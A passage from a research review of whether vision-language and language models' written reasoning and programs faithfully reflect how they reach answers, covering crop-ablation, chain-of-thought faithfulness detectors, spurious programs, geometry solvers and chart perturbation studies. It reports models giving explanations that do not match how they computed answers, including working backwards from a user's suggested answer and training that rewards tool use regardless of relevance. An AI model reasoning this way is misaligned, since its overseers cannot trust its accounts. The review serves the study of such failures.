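| HR-Bench 4K | Pixel-Reasoner | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| HR-Bench 8K | DeepEyes | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Pixel-Reasoner | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All of the changes in the text column, and none in the crop column, are statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence.

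The experiment shows only that the final answer depends much more on the text than on the crops. A crop could still have influenced the text, which stayed fixed throughout the experiment. If the model had zoomed in and written "the cup is red", those words remained when the software swapped the crop. The full picture also remained in the input.

A second measurement suggests that many crops were useless anyway. The researchers gave GPT-4o the crops and asked whether they supported the model's answer. On V\*Bench, the crops supported the answer in 50.0% of DeepEyes's solutions and 26.2% of Pixel-Reasoner's. GPT-4o could answer the question from the crops alone for 59.4% of DeepEyes's solutions and 41.0% of Pixel-Reasoner's. The type of question probably explains some of these failures, since results were far worse for questions about how two objects are arranged than for questions about one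 object.

Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for zooming in, whether or not they zoomed in on the right place. They trained a new model with an extra reward, given only if another model could answer from the crops alone. The reward was larger for smaller crops. On V\*Bench, the new model's crops supported the answer in 61.3% of solutions and contained enough information to answer the question in 75.9%. Wrong crops now lowered the model's accuracy by 3.7 points, a significant drop, though mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8. Across the models, more faithful reasoning did not consistently go with higher accuracy, so a higher score is not evidence that the steps have become more trustworthy.

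### True statements about the picture

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, checked whether each statement in a solution matches the picture. They call this visual faithfulness, but here it counts as correctness, because a sentence can describe a picture accurately without affecting the answer.

Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first writes its own description of the picture. It then separates steps that read something from the picture from steps that only reason, and marks each reading step as right or wrong. On 300 test questions, its labels correlated with those of human annotators at 0.93 for the type of step and at 0.69 for whether a reading was right. The error rates are therefore estimates, since the judge's labels match human labels fairly well but not perfectly.

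ThinkLite-VL, a small model, made errors in 8.4% of its reading steps on MMVP, a test of visual perception. The chance that a solution contains at least one such error grows with the number of reading steps. If errors were independent, it would be 58% for a solution with ten reading steps (1 − 0.916¹⁰).

The researchers then had a second model check the steps and make ThinkLite-VL rewrite any wrong reading before continuing.

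| Model that checks the steps | Wrong reading steps (%) | Correct answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |

With Claude as the checker, both columns improved. With Qwen, the share of wrong readings fell by about three quarters, but the model gave fewer correct answers. The small model was poor at finding its own mistakes, which limits how well a model can check its written steps by rereading them, at least for steps about pictures.

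In the StateLens experiments by Wang and colleagues, up to 18.2% of the correct answers came with a wrong fact, even after the models had learned to write the facts first. Having the models write out the calculation as well did not reliably lower this share. On the harder mixture of tasks, 8.2% of Qwen2.5's correct answers came with a wrong fact when it wrote only the facts in prose, and 10.5% did when it added the calculation.

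Some of these cases are faithful. In one example, Qwen2.5 had to say which of three groups of objects had the middle count, and it chose the right group despite miscounting one. If the true counts were 3, 5 and 8 and it wrote 6 for the 5, that group would still be in the middle, so the answer would follow from the wrong number. In a question about a sum, though, one wrong value should give a wrong total, so a correct total would mean that two errors had cancelled out or that the model had got the total some other way. The published percentages count right answers that come with wrong facts across all question types, so they don't measure how often models reach an answer without using what they wrote.

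### Rules that a model states and then breaks

A model can also write a clear rule and then not follow it. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) used about 20,000 line drawings in which colour covered anything from none to all of the object. Models were asked what share of an object had to be a given colour for them to call it that colour, and then what colour the drawn object was. Applying the rule only requires comparing two percentages.

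GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a familiar colour. For one drawing of an apple, it set the threshold at 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". It estimated the coloured share accurately when asked for it, so poor measurement wasn't the cause. With the amount of visible colour held equal, the model was 29 percentage points less likely to follow its rule for familiar objects than for plain shapes with no usual colour. The gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 points.

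Nemitz and colleagues contrast this with 173 people, who they say kept to their rules. However, people who gave their threshold at the start set it at 60% on average but began calling objects coloured at about 33%. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. That is plausible, but the known bias is 10% to 20%, which may be too small to explain the gap. Better evidence that people kept to their rules is that familiar objects made no difference to how well they followed them.

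For a chart question, the equivalent would be a model that writes the right formula and reads both bars correctly, but then gives a plausible figure for the company's growth instead of calculating it. A reader who checked only the formula and the values would miss this.

### When the model needs its steps

The strongest counterargument comes from problems too long for a direct answer, such as five-digit multiplication. If a model gets one of these right only after writing out the partial products, it must have used what it wrote, because it had no other way to reach the answer.

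In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) looked inside models as they solved controlled arithmetic problems with several steps. The models calculated each intermediate result while writing the reasoning, and had not worked out the answer by the time they finished reading the problem. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the internal calculation, at least on these tasks.

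The erasure experiments by He and colleagues also suggest that small networks relied on their written steps, since they were reduced to guessing without them. In the comparison between the square root and the cosine, the model used its steps to reach the answer when it could do each one, but worked backwards from a hint when it couldn't.

But the argument covers only problems that a model can't solve directly, and these become fewer as models improve. The two bars are a borderline case. Small models answer many such questions correctly when they respond immediately, so the sentences they write first may be a second, independent route to an answer they could already give. The argument also shows only that a model needed its written reasoning as a whole. A particular sentence may not have affected the answer, or the model may not have used it the way a reader would assume.

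### How important a step looks and how important it is

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps and then tested whether it shows in the text. Their measure is the change that a step makes to the model's chance of reaching its final answer:

importance of a step = P(same final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

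The researchers estimated each probability by cutting the solution off at that point, letting the model continue 50 times, and counting how often it reached the same answer.

In one competition geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have misread the question and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The general check left the model's chance of reaching its final answer unchanged. Checking point A uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, even though the two sentences look equally important.

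A step counted as consequential if it changed the probability by more than 10 points, with 95% confidence. Only 1.8% of steps in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, met this threshold. Solutions to the hardest competition problems nearly always contained at least one consequential step, while solutions to easier school problems had one less often. This fits the view that models depend more on their steps when a problem is hard.

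The next experiment tested whether other models could find the consequential steps by reading. Language models that simply rated each step did somewhat better than chance. Du and colleagues then trained models to do this and had them pick the 0.5% of steps they rated most important.

| Solutions | Picks that were consequential (%) | Estimated best possible (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ended in a wrong answer | 55 to 60 | about 61 |
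| Ended in the right answer | 8 to 16 | 72 |

The best possible score is below 100% because the importance of each step is an estimate from 50 continuations. On wrong solutions, the trained models scored close to this maximum. Du and colleagues suggest that some of these cases are easy, because many wrong solutions go wrong where the model states its answer. On correct solutions, most of the steps the trained models picked had made no difference. The text of a correct solution therefore gives little indication of which step made it succeed.

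The written reasoning mattered even less when the prompt suggested an answer. On 100 questions about everyday moral judgements, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions with at least one step that affected the answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, although the model still wrote out its reasoning.

This doesn't refute Kudo and colleagues, because an answer can depend on a step that has no importance by this measure. To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write 47 × 30 = 1410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then the sum. If it always gets 1410 right, its chance of reaching the correct answer is the same before and after that line, so the line scores zero even though the final sum depends on it. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logic problem.

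It also weakens another of their conclusions, that a model with a good chance of success from the first step has effectively solved the problem before it starts writing. They found that larger models, and models with a longer reasoning mode, more often had such a chance. For Qwen3-1.7B, the longer mode raised the share of solutions that began this way from 24% to 61%. But the continuations they counted were also written solutions, so the result may only show that the model could reliably do the work in writing.

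Their experiment does show that people who check a solution line by line can find false statements but can't tell which of the true ones mattered.

A model's internal activity may reveal more than its written solution. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS. It feeds a written solution through a model, records the internal vectors at each layer, and translates them into the words they make the model more likely to produce. A simple classifier then learns which patterns go with unfaithful reasoning. Across five test sets, the detector averaged about 74% accuracy with either of two models, on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful solutions equally so that guessing scores 50%. Language models that judged the text alone scored 50% and 58%.

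The comparison somewhat favors VERITAS because the judges were small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A more basic problem is that VERITAS takes its vectors from a model that reads the solution, which is usually not the model that wrote it. Many of the solutions came from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose internal activity the researchers did not use. The detector therefore finds signs of unfaithful reasoning in the reading model's activity, without any record of the calculation that produced the answer.

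One of the test sets also gives a rough idea of how common unfaithful solutions are. It contains 354 solutions to algebraic word problems by four models, and expert annotators labelled 81 of them (23%) as unfaithful. The annotators also judged the solutions from the text, so they could have missed an unfaithful one whose steps were clear and correct, like Claude's account of 36 + 59.

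## What a program lets a reader check

A reader can't tell from a written solution whether it describes what produced the answer. A program is a faithful record of the calculation, because the executor calculates the result from the program alone. The program for the two bars has three lines: `first = 37`, `second = 52`, and one that calculates the percentage increase. The executor doesn't receive the chart or the question, so the 40.5 can only come from these lines. Deleting the second line would make the executor stop with an error, whereas a model may redo a step deleted from its written reasoning and give the same answer.

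A program also allows checks that prose does not. Anyone can rerun it and get the same number, or test it on values whose answer they know. For bars of 50 and 75, a program for percentage increase should return 50, while one that wrongly divides by the second bar would return 33.3. Two equal bars would not reveal the error, because both formulas give 0. The executor also rejects malformed programs automatically, as GeoQA's does when it reports "no result".

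The guarantee covers only the executor's output. In systems such as VisTIRA, the model reads that output and then writes the final answer itself, so the answer again comes from forward passes. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes vision-language models that ignore what their image tools return and still guess the right answer. A reader who wants the guarantee has to take the number directly from the executor's output.

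### A misread bar

Suppose the model reads the first bar as 32 instead of 37:

```
first = 32
second = 52
increase = (second - first) / first * 100
```

The executor returns 62.5, but the true increase is 40.5%. The program still passes every check described so far. It returns 62.5 each time it runs, its formula is right for any pair of bars, and it is well-formed. A growth rate of 62.5% is also plausible, so a reader without the chart has no reason to suspect an error.

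Unlike a direct answer, the first line records which value the model used, but it doesn't show why the model used it. The model may have misjudged the axis, read a neighbouring bar, or worked backwards, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it chose a cosine that led to the user's suggested answer. If a user had suggested 62.5%, a model could pick 32 because it gives that result, and the program would be the same as if the model had read 32 from the chart. The program also doesn't show why the model chose the operation. A comment in the code, such as "growth relative to the first year", is only more written reasoning.

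Some programs leave reading the image to other networks, but they keep the intermediate answers, so a reader can narrow down where an error happened. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) gives an example from VisProg, where the question is whether a picture contains a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program finds both objects, cuts them out and runs a network on each one to check whether it is plastic. The program was right, but for the laptop the network gave "no" a score of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, so the final answer was wrong. The researchers inspected 100 examples from each of three datasets and found that most errors came from the networks and very few from the programs.

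### Right answers from wrong programs

A program can also return the right answer by a wrong method. Researchers call such programs spurious. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) illustrates this with a table of an athlete's race results. The version below leaves out the type of race. The last two races were relays, so their times are much longer.

| Venue | Year | Time | Position |
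| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary | 2001 | 47.12 | 2nd |
| Finland | 2003 | 46.69 | 1st |
| Germany | 2005 | 46.62 | 11th |
| Thailand | 2007 | 182.05 | 1st |
| China | 2008 | 180.32 | 7th |

The question is where the last 1st-place finish occurred, and the answer is Thailand. The next table shows one correct program and two spurious ones, with their results on the original table and after two invented changes that don't change the right answer.

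| Program | Original table | China's time becomes 183.00 | China's year becomes 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the last row with position 1st and return its venue | Thailand | Thailand | Thailand |
| Take the row with the longest time and return its venue | Thailand | China | Thailand |
| Subtract 1 from the year in the last row and return the venue for that year | Thailand | Thailand | no such row |

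Each change to the table exposes only one of the spurious programs, so a single test is not enough. Pasupat and Liang generated many altered tables, had crowd workers answer the question for some of them, and discarded the programs whose answers differed from the workers' answers. This ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs.

Spurious programs are common partly because people rarely write out correct programs for a model to learn from, since doing so is expensive. Researchers instead let the model try many programs and reinforce those that give the right answer, so all three programs above would get the same reward. *From Language to Programs* (2017) gives an example in which a model learns from a spurious program that "man in the yellow hat" refers to someone in a red shirt, then repeats the mistake on other questions.

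The risk depends on how easily a wrong program can reach the right answer by luck. On a yes-or-no question, it does so about half the time. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) uses a dataset that pairs each sentence with four different images, and it rewards a program only if the program answers correctly for all four. This cuts the chance of success by luck from 1/2 to 1/16.

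*Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how often programs about photographs give the right answer despite being wrong. People examined 100 programs that had given the right answer, all written by CodeLlama-7B, a small code-writing model. About 33% were wrong, and 23% of the 100 needed substantial rewriting. One sentence in the paper gives 33% as the share that were correct, but the paper's other figures contradict it. In a separate evaluation of 100 programs, two experienced programmers judged 23% to be less than fully correct.

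One remedy is the unit test, a standard software engineering tool that runs a program on an input with a known answer. A language model describes new pictures and gives the expected answer for each, and an image generator draws them. The system then picks, from five candidate programs, the one that passes the most tests. The share of right answers that came from flawed programs fell from 23% to 14%. Accuracy rose by 11.4 points over a single program, but taking the most common answer of the five programs would have given about 6 of those points without any tests. Human judges found only 75% of the tests correct.

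Panagopoulou and colleagues also used the test scores as the reward in training. Models trained this way scored on average 1.3 points higher than models rewarded for right answers. The gain is small given how much the scores varied between runs, but the method did not need the right answers.

*PropTest* (2024) uses simpler checks, such as whether the result is the right type of answer for the question. These checks catch some programs that run without errors but contain wrong logic. They would not catch the misread bar, because 62.5 is the right type of answer to a question about growth.

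Spurious programs seem to be much rarer when the answer is an exact number and the solver sees no answer choices. On Geometry3K, the large version of PGPSNet-v2 answered 72.8% of problems correctly and wrote the same program as the human annotators for 70.8%. So at most about 3% of its right answers came from a different program, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to many problems having several valid solutions. The type of question may therefore largely explain why spurious programs produced a third of the right answers in the study that used yes-or-no questions and almost none in this one, which asked for exact measurements, though the two studies also used different models.

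### Arithmetic, theorems and full deductions

A reader can also check more when each step spells out more of its reasoning. In an example from *AutoGPS* (Ping, Luo and colleagues, 2025), triangle MOP has a point N on side MO and a point Q on side MP. NQ is parallel to OP, MN = 6, NO = 3.6 and MQ = 5, and the task is to find PQ. The table compares the paper's full deduction with two shorter programs written for this report. In the programs, N0, N1 and N2 stand for 6, 3.6 and 5.

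| Level of detail | Solution | What the reader has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 3.6 × 5 = 18, then 18 / 6 = 3 | why these numbers, in this order |
| One theorem per step | `Proportion N1 N0 V0 N2`, meaning 3.6 / 6 = V0 / 5, so V0 = 3 | why the sides are in proportion |
| Full deduction | 16 steps: the parallel lines give equal angles, the angles make the triangles similar, so 6 / 9.6 = 5 / (5 + x) and x = 3 | whether the starting facts match the figure |

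GeoQA's language falls between the first two levels, since it mixes basic arithmetic with a few theorems.

Naming a theorem also lets software check whether the theorem applies, as well as whether the arithmetic is right. Multiplying 3.6 by 5 is always allowed, but a theorem applies only under certain conditions, and PGPSNet-v2 checks every step against them. The table shows how much each check added to the small model's accuracy on PGPS9K.

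| Checks in use | Example of a rejected step | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 59.7 |
| Right number of inputs | a theorem about three lengths, given only two | 60.8 |
| Also: the step is calculable | "Get x" when the earlier steps don't determine x | 62.4 |
| Also: the values meet the theorem's conditions | a theorem about lengths, given a negative one | 63.4 |

The negative length came from a mistake one step earlier, so the check can catch an error after it has already spread.

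Full deduction lets a reader check more of the solution. Ping and colleagues criticise earlier rule-based solvers, such as Inter-GPS, for turning the known facts and theorems into a large system of equations and solving it all at once. A reader can see which theorems these solvers applied but can't follow how the answer came out of the equations. AutoGPS instead limits its algebra to four kinds of step: substituting one expression for another, evaluating constants, solving an equation with one unknown, and solving a set of linear equations. It lists the premises, rule and conclusion for every step.

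The software derives everything it can until it reaches the answer, which takes 237 steps on average. It then works back to the shortest chain that leads to the answer, about 17 steps, and shows only that. The chain is part of the actual derivation, unlike an explanation that a model writes afterwards.

AutoGPS still needs networks to translate the picture and text into formal statements. Before solving, the software checks the statements for contradictions, such as three points that lie on one line and also form a triangle, and sends them back for correction. It also adds facts that the statements imply but leave out. Without this stage, accuracy on Geometry3K fell from 75.4% to 55.5%.

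| Test | GPT-4o alone (%) | AutoGPS with GPT-4o (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometry3K, no options | 46.3 | 75.4 |
| Geometry3K, four options | 57.1 | 81.6 |
| PGPS9K, no options | 37.2 | 75.3 |
| PGPS9K, four options | 46.0 | 81.5 |

These scores count a problem as solved if any of three attempts is right, so they are higher than single-attempt scores would be. When Ping and colleagues gave the solver human-checked descriptions of the Geometry3K problems, it solved 94.5% of them without answer options. Translating the problems automatically lowered this by 19 points, to 75.4%.

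Ping and colleagues then had three experts judge the solution steps for 100 problems that AutoGPS and three general models had all answered correctly. A solution counted as sound only if every step was valid. AutoGPS's solutions were sound in 99 cases, InternVL3's in 71, GPT-4o's in 68 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's in 67. So about three in ten of the general models' solutions had at least one faulty step despite reaching the right answer, although most of the problems were simple. The faults were mainly misapplied theorems, labels attached to the wrong part of the figure, and misunderstood relationships, with few algebra errors. The three general models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones probably do better.

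In AutoGPS's one failure, the label "13" in the figure could belong to either of two neighbouring segments, and the system attached it to the wrong one. The deductions that followed were valid and the answer was right, so a reader who checked every step without looking at the figure would find no error.

### Checking the reading

To catch that kind of mistake, or the misread bar, a reader has to go back to the picture. One way is to redraw the chart from the values in the program and compare the two charts side by side. A bar drawn at 32 would be about a seventh shorter than the original bar at 37, a difference that is easy to see.

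Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built a system that redraws charts in this way (*Chartographer*, 2026). A vision-language model writes down a chart's data and the code to draw it. The system runs the code, and the model compares the result with the original and corrects the differences, up to five times. People review doubtful cases, such as ambiguous labels. Of 462 chart questions from three benchmarks, 440 remained after this process. Most of the rest involved charts too dense or unusual to reproduce.

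The researchers compared all 98 redrawn charts from ChartMuseum, the hardest of the three sources for most of the models, with the originals and found only minor differences, none of which made a question unanswerable. However, a model that misreads a value may also miss the difference when it compares the two charts, so human review matters. A matching chart also confirms only the values, since a program could redraw the chart perfectly and still divide by the wrong bar.

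The second way is to change the data and ask the question again. If the bars become 40 and 50, the right answer is 25%, and a model that still answers 40.5% was probably not reading the chart. Jiang and colleagues made ten altered versions of each chart and had software calculate the new answers from the data. The table shows accuracy on ChartMuseum.

| Model | Original charts (%) | Redrawn, same data (%) | Redrawn, new data (%) |
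| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.5 | 21.1 | 22.3 |

The three stronger models did about as well on the redrawn charts as on the originals but lost 16 to 18 points when the data changed, so the redrawing itself doesn't explain the drop. The effect varies by benchmark. GPT-5.4 lost only about a point on ChartQA (92.7% to 91.6%) and gained three points on CharXiv, a set of scientific charts.

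The researchers also looked at ChartMuseum questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart. On the altered versions, the commercial models gave the correct new answer 57.9% of the time, their old answer, now wrong, 9.4% of the time, and another wrong answer 32.7% of the time. One chart showed activities as bands along an age axis, and the question was which "time waster" lasted longest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered watching television for the original chart. It gave the same answer for the altered chart, where it was wrong, with an explanation that fitted the original better.

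Repeated answers like this suggest that a model may remember a published chart or its answer, but they don't prove it, because the two charts also looked alike. Some other failures happen because the altered chart is harder, as when the peak of a line moves to a month that the axis doesn't label. Others happen because the test uses questions that the model got right once, sometimes by a lucky guess. Luck doesn't explain all the failures, though. When Jiang and colleagues ran five GPT models twice more, 67% of the models' failures on ChartMuseum happened in all three runs.

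When the code crops the picture, a reader can check the crop directly. Hou and colleagues checked the crops made by DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner and, like Liu and colleagues, found many useless ones. On V\*Bench, only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that showed the object in question. Hou and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards the final answer or the mere use of a tool, which is much like the cause of spurious programs. Their own model, CodeV, writes Python to process the image and gets an extra reward in training when the output helps with the question. The judge that gives this reward is shown the question and the output but not the code or the reasoning, because judging those proved unreliable and expensive.

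Altered charts could test programs in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues scored only the final answers, but if a model wrote a program for every version of a chart, software could compare the values in each program with the data behind that version. The software would flag `first = 32` as a misreading. A wrong formula would show up separately, as a wrong result from correct values.
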